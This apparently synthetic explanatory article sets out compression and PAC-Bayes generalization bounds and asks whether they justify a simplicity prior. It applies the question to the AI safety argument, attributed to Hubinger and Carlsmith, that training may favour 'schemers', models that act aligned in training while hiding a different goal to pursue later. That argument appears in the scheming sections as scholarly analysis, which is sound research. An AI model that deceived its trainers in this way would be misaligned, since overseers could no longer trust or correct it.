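# Compression generalization bounds and the case for a simplicity prior in deep learning

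## Compression, priors and the argument about scheming

Compression generalization bounds are theorems guaranteeing that a neural network that can be written down in few bits will do nearly as well on new data as on its training data. They belong to statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule fitted to examples will also work on new ones. For a long time the guarantees were too weak to be informative for networks of practical size, but researchers have obtained informative ones for image classifiers since 2017 and for language models since 2023.

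The bounds also bear on an argument in AI safety. Some researchers expect training to favour networks with short descriptions, and infer that it may also favour certain goals, including goals that would lead an AI system to deceive the people who train it. If large networks compress well, that seems to be evidence that training favours short descriptions. It is less clear how much can be concluded about goals, and the answer depends on exactly what "short description" and "prior" mean.

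### Training and new data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each possible label. Once the weights are fixed, the network is one function from inputs to predictions, which learning theorists call a hypothesis.

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that is high when predictions are poor. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. For a small random batch of training examples, the computer works out how the loss $L$ would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves all the weights $w$ a short way in the direction that lowers it:

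$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) consists of many thousands of such steps, each on a fresh batch.

Empirical risk is the average loss over the training sample. Low empirical risk alone does not show that a network will do well on new data, since a lookup table of the training examples would also achieve it. Users need low population risk, which is the expected loss on new data from the training distribution. A generalization bound guarantees, with a stated probability, that population risk exceeds empirical risk by at most a computed amount. The bound is vacuous if the resulting upper limit on population risk is no better than the risk of random guessing.

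Older bounds computed that amount from the whole set of hypotheses a network could represent with some setting of its weights. One measure of the set, the VC dimension, is the largest number of data points that its members can label in every possible way. Another, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best-fitting member matches labels chosen by coin toss, on average. Both measure how easily the set can fit arbitrary labels, because a good fit to the real labels is evidence of a real pattern only if the set could not have fit random labels equally well.

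Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found that practical networks are flexible enough to fit random labels. They trained standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training set both times. On new photographs, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on the random ones. Both runs used the same architecture, optimiser and settings, and fitting the random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images of pure pixel noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted about a million random labels with 95.2% training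 accuracy.

If a set of hypotheses can fit random labels, its Rademacher complexity is close to 1, the maximum, and any generalisation bound computed from it is vacuous. Bounds based on the VC dimension are vacuous for much the same reason. Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output changes when one training example changes, is a property of the algorithm alone. Because it doesn't depend on the labels, it can't distinguish a run that generalises from one that memorises.

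The title of that paper called for rethinking generalization. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that no rethinking was necessary, because an old family of bounds already avoids the problem. These bounds depend on the weight each hypothesis receives in advance, not on the size of the hypothesis set. His running example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. When the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, although the polynomial has enough terms to pass through pure noise and will do so if the data are only noise.

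The penalty in this example is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method choose one hypothesis over another that fits the training data equally well. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained twenty small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. With true labels, the networks' predictions on new images largely matched. With random labels, their predictions matched on the training images but were confident and conflicting on new ones, where every label was equally likely across starting weights. Attri and Guth cautiously interpret this as a sign that networks use no inductive bias when they memorise arbitrary labels.

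### Code lengths as probabilities

Compression bounds measure how simple a hypothesis is by the number of bits needed to describe it. A code assigns each object a string of bits, called a codeword, and the object's description length is the number of bits in its codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can go through a sequence of codewords from left to right and know where each one ends. For example, if the objects A, B, C and D have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, the string 110010 can only mean C, A, B.

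Short codewords are scarce. Once A has the codeword 0, no other codeword can start with 0, and A has used up half of all possible strings. In general a codeword of $L$ bits uses up a fraction $2^{-L}$. The Kraft inequality turns this into a budget: a prefix code with lengths $L_1, L_2, \ldots$ exists if and only if

$$\sum_i 2^{-L_i} \le 1$$

The four codewords above use the whole budget, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) represent each codeword as an interval of length $2^{-L}$ on the line from 0 to 1, and no two intervals overlap.

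Positive numbers that sum to at most 1 can serve as probabilities, with some probability left unassigned if the sum is less than 1. So every prefix code defines a weighting of the objects it describes, in which each extra bit halves the weight. Conversely, any probability distribution $P$ yields a prefix code with lengths $-\log_2 P$, rounded up. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this correspondence as the formal basis for treating a complexity measure as a prior, a weighting of hypotheses fixed before the data are seen.

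Probabilities can be converted into description lengths as well as the reverse, so calling a hypothesis "simple" can mean only that it is probable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). Suppose that a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" then takes about one bit, and "a man with brown hair and a dog" takes several, only because fewer people fit the second description. Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler hypotheses are more likely, is a substantive claim only if simplicity is not itself defined by the probabilities.

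### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

The best-known candidate for an independent measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(h), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs h in a chosen programming language. For example, the Python program `print("01"*500)` produces a string of 1,000 binary digits, consisting of 01 repeated 500 times, with only 15 characters, or 120 bits at eight bits a character. A string that records 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one in 500 of these strings has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

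No algorithm can compute K for every object, but compressing an object by any method gives an upper bound, which is the size of the compressed file plus the length of the decompressor. Neural networks can be bounded in this way too. A large file does not prove that K is large, because there may be a shorter program that nobody has found.

K also depends on the programming language. One could design a language with a single short command that prints those 1,000 coin tosses, and in that language the patternless string would be simple. But a program written for one language will run in another if an interpreter comes first, so K differs between two languages by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever the object. Theorists usually ignore this constant, but Carlsmith finds it unclear whether one can do so in an argument about scheming. He often prefers a rougher measure, the number of weights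 a network uses to encode an algorithm.

The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, gives a hypothesis h a weight proportional to $2^{-K(h)}$. The programs must form a prefix code for the weights to have a finite sum. With the program lengths above, the alternating string gets a weight of roughly $2^{-120}$ and the coin tosses roughly $2^{-1000}$. Wilson points out that a generalization bound is valid for any prior, including one unrelated to how the network was trained. A badly chosen prior only makes the bound loose.

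### Description length as a rule for choosing

The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the hypothesis that minimises the bits needed to encode the hypothesis plus the bits needed to encode the data given that hypothesis. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains this as a two-part code, in which the sender first encodes a hypothesis and then uses it to encode the data.

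Suppose that 1,000 binary digits contain 100 ones in no discernible order. Sending them directly takes 1,000 bits. A sender can instead start by stating the hypothesis that each digit is a 1 with probability 0.100, which takes about 10 bits. Under that hypothesis, each 0 takes 0.15 bits to encode and each 1 takes 3.3 bits, so the digits take about 469 bits and the whole message takes about 479. A hypothesis that lists all the digits takes 1,000 bits to state and leaves nothing else to send.

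Memorisation corresponds to listing every label. If the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are given random labels, each label contains $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, for a total of about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces all these labels from the images has no description much shorter than that, except by chance, but one that has found the pattern in the true labels may have a far shorter description.

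### Scheming, and the argument in five steps

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because that serves a different goal, which it pursues later. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2022) in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls this deceptive alignment. In training, a schemer and a model that has the intended goal would behave alike.

Hubinger concludes that the inductive bias must decide between them, and illustrates this with an example he credits to the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to classify blue objects of one shape and red objects of another, and is then tested with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape fit the training data equally well, but he says the network always sorts by colour.

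An argument from the compression bounds to scheming would run as follows.

1. Trained networks are highly compressible. Their compressed size is far below what a count of their weights would suggest.
2. Short description guarantees generalization. A hypothesis that fits enough training data and takes few bits to write down will do well on new data from the same distribution.
3. So training approximately minimises description length. Among the hypotheses that fit the data, SGD tends to find one of the shortest.
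4. This preference also settles what the data leave open, including goals. Where two goals would produce the same behaviour in training, the network ends up with the one that is shorter to describe.
5. Schemers can have goals with shorter descriptions, so training favours them.

The researchers who derived the bounds claim steps 1 and 2. Wilson also goes some way towards step 3, citing separate experiments as showing that neural networks, especially large transformers, favour low Kolmogorov complexity. He is explaining why one kind of model predicts well on many sorts of data, and he does not discuss goals.

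Steps 3 to 5 come from Hubinger's analysis. Step 3 relies on a scenario he calls low path dependence, in which similar training runs converge on essentially the same simple solution whatever happens early on. His evidence includes grokking, where a network trained on arithmetic performs poorly for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD reaches a particular solution about as often as random sampling would among weights that fit the data well. In 2022 he leaned only slightly towards this scenario and said that the inductive biases of machine learning are poorly understood. He also argued that deceptive alignment is likely in the opposite scenario, where the route through training matters, but that argument does not rely on description length.

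For step 5, Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code for the algorithm that the weights implement. He treats a model as three parts whose lengths add up: a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective. Any model that performs well needs about the same world model and procedure, so differences in length come from the objective. A model with the intended goal must contain a full specification of what its trainers want. A second kind contains only a pointer to that specification, such as "whatever this person wants", but still needs enough code to identify what the pointer refers to. A schemer can have whichever long-term objective takes the least code to specify, such as making paperclips, and infer from its world model that it should please its trainers for now. If the intended goal is complicated enough, the schemer has the shortest code. Hubinger grants that a schemer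 needs more computation to reach each answer, so a preference for fast algorithms would make it less likely.

According to Carlsmith, Hubinger imagines that SGD selects a model with probability proportional to its simplicity. Carlsmith does not take this for granted, and he distinguishes two ways simplicity could matter. SGD might favour simpler models even among those with equal reward, or simplicity might raise reward indirectly, because a goal that takes up fewer weights leaves more free for other work. He separates both from the counting argument for scheming, which starts from the claim that many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour and needs no premise about description length.

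## How a compression bound works

Step 2 of this argument, that a short description guarantees generalization, is a theorem with a short proof. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) first limits the chance that a lucky sample makes any one hypothesis look better than it is. It then divides a small permitted chance of failure among all the hypotheses and adds up the shares.

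### One hypothesis

We fix a hypothesis h before seeing any data, then test it on n examples. The loss is 1 when h gives the wrong label and 0 otherwise. The empirical risk R̂(h) is the fraction of the sample that h mislabels, and the population risk R(h) is the probability that h mislabels a new example. The two will usually be close, but on a lucky sample R̂(h) may fall below R(h) by a margin of t or more.

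Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Applied to an exponential of the gap between the two risks, with any positive number s, this gives

$$\Pr\left[R(h)-\hat R(h)\ge t\right]\;\le\; e^{-snt}\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{sn(R(h)-\hat R(h))}\right]$$

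where $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over all the samples that could have turned up. The exponential inside the brackets is a product of n factors, one per example. If the examples are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, and Hoeffding proved that each of those means is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ when the loss lies between 0 and 1. The proof uses the independence of the examples here and nowhere else. The right-hand side is now at most $e^{ns^2/8-snt}$, which is smallest at $s=4t$, so

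$$\Pr\left[R(h)-\hat R(h)\ge t\right]\;\le\; e^{-2nt^2}$$

Let δ be the chance of failure we accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives $t=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, t is 0.005. So with 95% probability, the error rate on new data is less than half a percentage point above the error rate on the sample. If the sample consisted of 6,000 images repeated ten times each, the examples would not be independent, and we would have to use n = 6,000.

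### Many hypotheses at once

A trained network does not qualify as h, because training uses the sample to select it. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times. The chance that a person named in advance gets ten heads is about one in a thousand, but the chance that at least one of them does is 62%. Applying the single-hypothesis bound to a trained network is the same mistake as picking out someone who got ten heads and concluding that the coin is biased.

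The remedy is to make the guarantee hold for every hypothesis simultaneously, so that it covers whichever one training picks. A prior P gives each hypothesis a weight P(h), and the weights sum to at most 1. Allow each hypothesis to fail with probability P(h)·δ, which means choosing its margin t(h) so that

$$e^{-2n\,t(h)^2}=P(h)\,\delta$$

The chance that at least one hypothesis fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances. That sum is $\sum_h P(h)\,\delta\le\delta$. Solving for t(h) then gives the bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

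$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The square root is the penalty, which grows as the prior weight P(h) shrinks and falls as the number of examples n rises. The failure probability δ hardly matters, because reducing it from 0.05 to 0.0001 adds only about 6 to the numerator, which is typically in the thousands for a neural network. This probability is over the draw of the training sample. With δ = 0.05, all hypotheses stay within their limits at once in at least 95% of samples.

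Adding up the chances does not require the hypotheses to be independent. Two similar networks tend to fail on the same samples, and the sum counts those samples twice, which makes the bound looser than it might be but still valid.

The simplest prior gives each of M hypotheses the same probability, P(h) = 1/M. The term ln(1/P(h)) then becomes ln M, which Alquier describes as the penalty for having to learn which of the M predictors is best. This penalty is far too large for neural networks. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for reading digits, has 431,000 weights in one common version. Stored at 32 bits each, they allow $2^{13{,}792{,}000}$ different settings. With 60,000 examples, an equal prior over those settings adds about 890 percentage points to the bound on the error rate, which cannot exceed 100%. An informative bound therefore needs a prior that gives the trained network a much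 higher probability than 1/M.

### From prior weight to compressed size

Lotfi and colleagues use the Solomonoff prior, with weights proportional to $2^{-K(h)}$, and put the network's compressed size in bits, C(h), in place of the uncomputable K(h). They may do so because

$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}\;\le\;K(h)\ln 2\;\le\;C(h)\ln 2+2\ln C(h)$$

Dividing $2^{-K(h)}$ by the sum of all such terms turns it into a probability. By the Kraft inequality, that sum is at most 1, so the division cannot lower the weight of h, which gives the first inequality. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, converts bits into the natural logarithms that the bound uses.

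The second inequality holds because a compressed file, together with its decoder, gives an upper bound on K(h). Replacing K(h) with a larger number raises the limit on R(h), so a poor compression method gives a weaker but still valid guarantee.

C(h) need not count the decoder, which includes the decompression program, the architecture and the random starting weights. These are the same for every hypothesis, so a researcher who fixes them before looking at the data can treat them as part of the programming language. Any choice made after seeing the data adds bits to the description. If a researcher tries eight combinations of settings and keeps the best, the description needs three more bits to identify which one it was.

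The term 2 ln C(h) accounts for the extra bits that mark where the file ends. There are $2^L$ possible files of L bits, so if each contributed $2^{-L}$ to the Kraft sum, the files of a single length would bring it to its limit of 1. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) instead assigns a file of L bits a code length of $L+2\log_2 L+1$ bits. All the files of length L then contribute a total of $1/(2L^2)$, and the sum over every possible length is $\pi^2/12$, or about 0.82. Lotfi and colleagues drop the final bit from the formula, which makes no practical difference.

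A compression bound can rest on measured code lengths alone, without the network's true Kolmogorov complexity K(h). In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) build a prior directly from the compression scheme. A network with a code of C bits gets a weight proportional to $2^{-C}$, times a factor that depends on the code's length. They make that factor equal for all lengths up to $2^{72}$ bits, which adds a constant 72 bits to the code length in the bound.

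### A worked example

The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) trained a LeNet-5 classifier on MNIST within a small random subspace of its weights, then rounded the result. This compressed the classifier to 0.38 KB, or about 3,110 bits, since they count 8,192 bits to the kilobyte.

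The code contributes 3,110 × 0.693, or about 2,158, to the numerator of the penalty. Marking its length contributes 2 ln 3,110, or about 16, and the confidence level contributes ln 20, or about 3. The total is about 2,177, and the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2{,}177}{2\times 60{,}000}}\approx 0.135$$

With 95% confidence, this classifier's error rate on new digits is at most 13.5 percentage points above its error rate on the training images.

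The published bound for this network is 11.6% in total, which is lower than the penalty alone, because Lotfi and colleagues use the same compressed size in a tighter inequality. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the loss, so it allows for as much random variation as in the share of heads among n coin tosses. The error rate of an accurate classifier varies much less.

The improvement is easiest to see for a hypothesis that makes no errors on the sample. If its true error rate is ε, the chance of getting n independent examples right is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this equal to the allowance P(h)·δ gives

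$$\varepsilon = 1-e^{-B},\qquad B=\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{n}$$

For the MNIST classifier, B is 2,177/60,000, or 0.036, so a network of that size with no training errors would have a guaranteed error rate of at most 3.6%. Four times as much data cuts this bound to about a quarter but only halves the square-root penalty.

Olivier Catoni, a statistician, proved an inequality in 2007 that covers the cases in between. Without some small corrections, it is

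$$R(h)\;\le\;\min_{\gamma>0}\;\frac{1-e^{-\gamma\hat R(h)-B}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}$$

The number γ sets how heavily the training errors count relative to the description length, and the corrections account for choosing it after seeing the data. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) proves a version that holds for every γ at once and is also only slightly looser. For a training error of 4% and a code of 3,110 bits, Catoni's formula gives a bound of about 11.6%, the published figure, and the square-root form gives 17.5%.

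The table compares the two forms at several compressed sizes, with 60,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and no training errors.

| Compressed size | Square-root form | Catoni form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 KB | 13.5% | 3.6% |
| 6.23 KB | 54% | 45% |
| 24.3 KB | 107% | 90% |
| 1 MB | 696% | 100% |

The second row gives the effective size that Zhou and colleagues reached with their own LeNet-5, for which they report a bound of 46%. They note that Catoni's form is significantly tighter when the description is long relative to the number of examples.

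For a network compressed to 1 MB, neither form of the bound is informative. Reducing the square-root penalty to 13.5 percentage points would take about 160 million training examples.

### When a bound is vacuous

A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the error rate or loss of random guessing. On MNIST, guessing among ten digits gives an error rate of 90%, so a bound of 90% or more is vacuous. A language model that guesses uniformly among V possible tokens has an error rate of 1 − 1/V and a loss of $\log_2 V$ bits per token, which is 15.62 bits for the GPT-2 models that Lotfi and colleagues studied in 2024. When there are many classes, a non-vacuous bound can still be weak, since a guaranteed error rate of 99% is non-vacuous on a task with a thousand classes.

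The third row of the table shows where the standard comes from. With no training errors, Catoni's bound reaches 90%, the error rate of random guessing, when the network's description takes up about 199,000 bits, or $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits per training image. A list of the 60,000 training labels takes up the same space, so the bound is better than random guessing only if the network's description is shorter than that list.

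A bound may be vacuous only because nobody has found a short enough code, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a network does badly on new data. Lotfi and colleagues stated in 2022 that their results show compressibility implies generalization, but made no claim about the reverse.

### A distribution over networks

The bound so far fails for a continuous prior over real-valued weights, because any single setting of the weights has probability zero and ln(1/P(h)) is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by giving a guarantee for a distribution Q over networks instead of a single network. Q may depend on the training data, and could be the trained network with a little random noise added to each weight, for example. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the prior.

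In place of ln(1/P(h)), the penalty contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between Q and the prior. When there are finitely many hypotheses, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$$

The divergence is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on networks that P gives little weight. If Q puts all its probability on one network h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the term in the earlier bound.

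The proof that Alquier gives begins with the same exponential as before. For any fixed h and any λ > 0, the mean of $e^{\lambda(R(h)-\hat R(h))}$ over samples is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8n}$. The next step averages this over hypotheses according to P, and because P does not depend on the sample, one can take the two averages in either order. The last ingredient is an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan. It converts an average over P into one over any other distribution, at the price of the divergence: for any bounded function f of the hypotheses,

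$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[f(h)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{f(h)}\right]$$

Taking f(h) to be λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) and applying Markov's inequality again shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{\lambda}$$

The best λ would turn the last two terms into the familiar square root. But that value depends on Q, and so on the data, while the proof needs a λ fixed in advance. David McAllester's bound of 1999 removes λ for a small extra charge:

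$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{n}{\delta}+2}{2n-1}}$$

For the MNIST classifier, with Q concentrated on the one network, the extra term raises the penalty from 13.47 points to 13.51. Catoni's inequality has a PAC-Bayes version too, which replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the divergence. Zhou and colleagues used this version for their image classifiers, as did Lotfi and colleagues in 2022.

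The KL divergence can also be read as a description length, using an argument known as "bits back". Suppose that 1,024 networks do equally well, and that each has a codeword of 3,000 bits. A sender with no preference among them can use ten bits of an unrelated message to choose which one to send. A receiver who knows which 1,024 networks were acceptable can recover those ten bits from the choice, so the network's net description length is only 2,990 bits. In general, sending a network drawn from Q takes $\sum_h Q(h)\log_2(1/P(h))$ bits on average, and the receiver recovers $\sum_h Q(h)\log_2(1/Q(h))$ of them from the choice. The difference is the KL divergence in bits.

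If a network tolerates noise in its weights, fewer bits count towards its size in the bound, because many nearby settings would serve equally well. Zhou and colleagues added noise to each non-zero weight of their compressed LeNet-5 with a negligible loss of accuracy, which reduced the size used in the bound from 8.1 to 6.23 KB. But the resulting guarantee applies only to the average error rate of networks drawn from Q, whereas the bound based on ln(1/P(h)) applies to a single network with fixed weights.

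### What the theorem assumes

The basic bound depends on the following assumptions.

- The prior does not depend on the training data. Otherwise one could train a network first, give it a prior weight of 1, and claim a penalty of half a percentage point for a network that had memorised its sample. It is legitimate to build a prior from one part of the data if R̂(h) and n then refer only to the other part.
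- The examples are independent draws from one source, and the population risk is the expected loss on that same source. The MNIST figure is a guarantee about further digits from the MNIST distribution. Consecutive words of a text are not independent, so the bound does not apply to them one by one.
- The loss is bounded. If it ranges over an interval of length Δ, the square-root penalty is Δ times as large. The logarithmic loss of a language model has no upper limit, because the model may give almost no probability to the word that actually comes next. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) solve this by mixing a small uniform probability into every prediction.
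- The hypotheses are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any network stored on a computer meets this condition, since it consists of finitely many bits. Wilson states the theorem in this form, and Lotfi and colleagues state it for a finite set.

The risk and the description length must also belong to the same hypothesis. Rounding a network's weights changes its predictions at least slightly, so the bound uses the compressed network's training errors and applies to that network. It does not automatically carry over to the original.

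The proof needs only that the prior's weights sum to at most 1 and that nobody adjusted them to the sample, so the prior does not have to be true. Zhou and colleagues introduce theirs as a statement about which networks are plausible, which is a sensible way to look for a good prior. But a prior that gave half its weight to one arbitrary network with a million patternless parameters would also be valid. The bound would even guarantee that this network's error rate is within about 0.6 points of its training error, though its training error would almost certainly be terrible. A well-matched prior still helps. In the decision trees that *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) discusses, extra weight on certain trees tightens the bound if it reflects the true distribution and may loosen it if it does not.

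The theorem's guarantee holds for all hypotheses at once, so it applies to the one that SGD finds or one that a person picks by hand, whether or not the learner used the prior. The calculation uses the compressed size of the network after training. A learning algorithm with no preference for short descriptions would therefore get the same guarantee if it arrived at the same network.

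## Whether the bounds justify Occam's razor

As a claim about evidence, Occam's razor means that when two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the simpler one is likely to do better on new data. Compression bounds give a tighter guarantee for a hypothesis with a shorter description, but this doesn't prove the razor. The proof of the bounds only requires researchers to fix the prior before they see the data, and a prior that favours short descriptions is one of many they could choose.

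### Naming a hypothesis in advance

If a researcher assigns half of the prior probability in advance to an arbitrary network with a million patternless weights, the network's penalty with 60,000 examples is only about 0.6 percentage points, because ln(1/P(h)) is just ln 2. Under a prior that halves the probability with every extra bit, the same network, stored at 32 bits a weight, would have a penalty of about 1,360 points. The MNIST classifier with the 3,110-bit code has a penalty of 13.5 points, so the arbitrary network would have a much better guarantee under the first prior if it fit the training images equally well.

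A network chosen without regard to the data would almost certainly not fit it. Such a network mislabels about 90% of images in ten classes, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it mislabels 5% or fewer of 60,000 images is less than 1 in $10^{37{,}000}$. Anyone who chose a network in advance and then saw it succeed would have excellent reason to trust it, however complicated it was, because the tight guarantee comes from choosing the network before seeing the data.

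Adding the arbitrary network to a prior loosens the bounds for the other hypotheses very little. If the researcher halves the probability of every hypothesis in a short-description prior and gives the freed half to the arbitrary network, every other hypothesis's description in effect becomes one bit longer. The MNIST classifier's penalty stays at 13.5 points.

The one limit on this freedom is that a prior over infinitely many hypotheses can't favour complexity indefinitely. The weights sum to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 0.001 or above, and the same reasoning applies to any other threshold. In any language, the weights must therefore eventually shrink towards zero as descriptions get longer. But this decline may begin only after a trillion bits, so the limit has no bearing on networks of practical size.

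### What the bound counts as simple

In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of his report on scheming, Carlsmith distinguishes three notions of simplicity. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as a program in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" is the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. "Trivial simplicity" just means high prior probability.

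The theorem measures simplicity only in the trivial sense of high prior probability, since the hypothesis enters the penalty only through ln(1/P(h)). An arbitrary network given half the prior weight has a one-bit codeword, so it counts as extremely simple in this sense.

When researchers base the prior on a compression method, the penalty depends on the network's compressed size. This is an upper bound on the length of its shortest description in one particular language, and that length doesn't count the architecture, the decompressor or the random starting weights. Wilson makes the exclusion of the architecture explicit by writing K(h|A) for the length of the shortest program for h given the architecture A.

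The choice of language can greatly change the length of a network's description. The LeNet-5 network for MNIST has 431,000 starting weights. If coin tosses had produced them, describing the trained network in plain Python could take 13.8 million bits, compared with 3,110 in the researchers' language. Like the arbitrary network above, the starting weights are a long patternless string that someone fixed before looking at the data, which is why the bound is valid.

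Compressed size is also a poor measure of parameter simplicity. Lotfi and colleagues trained that LeNet-5 within a random subspace, so adjusting a small set of numbers changed all 431,000 weights together. The network uses every weight but compresses to only 3,110 bits. Carlsmith counts weights because they are a resource SGD has to work with, and a compression bound doesn't show how many of them a given algorithm uses.

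### The argument from learning theory

The claim that learning theory supports Occam's razor goes back to a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth. Tom Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2023) quotes their statement that "Occam's Razor produces hypotheses that with high probability will be predictive of future observations".

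The theorem of Blumer and colleagues concerns what they called Occam algorithms, which *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) defines as follows. The algorithm receives m examples labelled by an unknown rule whose description takes ℓ bits. In a reasonable time, it must find a rule that fits every example and takes at most $\ell^c m^\alpha$ bits, where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but less than 1. The description may therefore grow with the number of examples, but more slowly than that number. Blumer and colleagues did not require the shortest rule because finding it is computationally intractable for some kinds of rule.

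The proof resembles that of the compression bound. There are fewer than $2^{L+1}$ descriptions of up to L bits, and a rule with error rate ε fits m independent examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The chance that any rule with an error rate of ε or more fits them all is therefore at most

$$2^{L+1}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose the unknown rule takes 100 bits, with c = 1 and α = 1/2. With 60,000 examples, the algorithm may return a rule of up to about 24,500 bits, and the error rate is guaranteed to be at most about 25%. With six million examples, the guaranteed maximum falls to 2.8%.

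The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already studied the connection in 1978 and drew a different lesson. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, Pearl points out that any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results, so short descriptions help only because there are few of them.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, illustrates this in his note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. His learner considers only programs whose serial numbers are primes no greater than n, the number of examples. There are about n/ln n of these, so the chance that any of them with an error rate of q or more fits all the data is at most about $n(1-q)^n/\ln n$. A random set of the same density would give the same bound. With 60,000 examples, the serial numbers have at most 16 binary digits, so these programs are short. But the bound would not change if every serial number began with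 the same million patternless digits, provided they were fixed before the data were seen.

Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, argued against the evidential version of the razor in 1999. Sterkenburg reports that Domingos distinguished it from a preference for simplicity for its own sake. On his reading, the theorems show only that if we pick a small set of hypotheses before seeing the data, and one of them happens to fit, it will probably do well on new data. They don't show which set to pick.

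Herrmann (2020) turns this objection into a theorem in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*. His "Anti-Occam" algorithm needs no more examples than an Occam algorithm, even though it chooses from the most complex hypotheses instead of an equal number of the simplest ones. He argues that if Blumer's theorem justified favouring simple hypotheses, this one would justify favouring complex ones.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the Anti-Occam algorithm is not well defined in general, because when there are infinitely many descriptions, none is the most complex. They also argue that, unlike the Anti-Occam algorithm, Occam algorithms always search a set that contains the unknown rule, because the length limit $\ell^c m^\alpha$ is never below ℓ. A set chosen on other grounds may leave that rule out unless the learner already knows something about it. A learner who knows nothing about the rule can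 start with short descriptions and keep raising the limit until one fits.

This is a good practical reason to search in order of length, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't claim it is more than that. They grant that any other discrete measure with an obvious minimum could in principle organise the search, and they agree with Herrmann that the theorem is not evidence that simpler hypotheses are truer. They suspect that Blumer and colleagues' remarks on the razor were "decorative prose", which scientists add to give technical work a wider context.

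### A justification relative to assumptions

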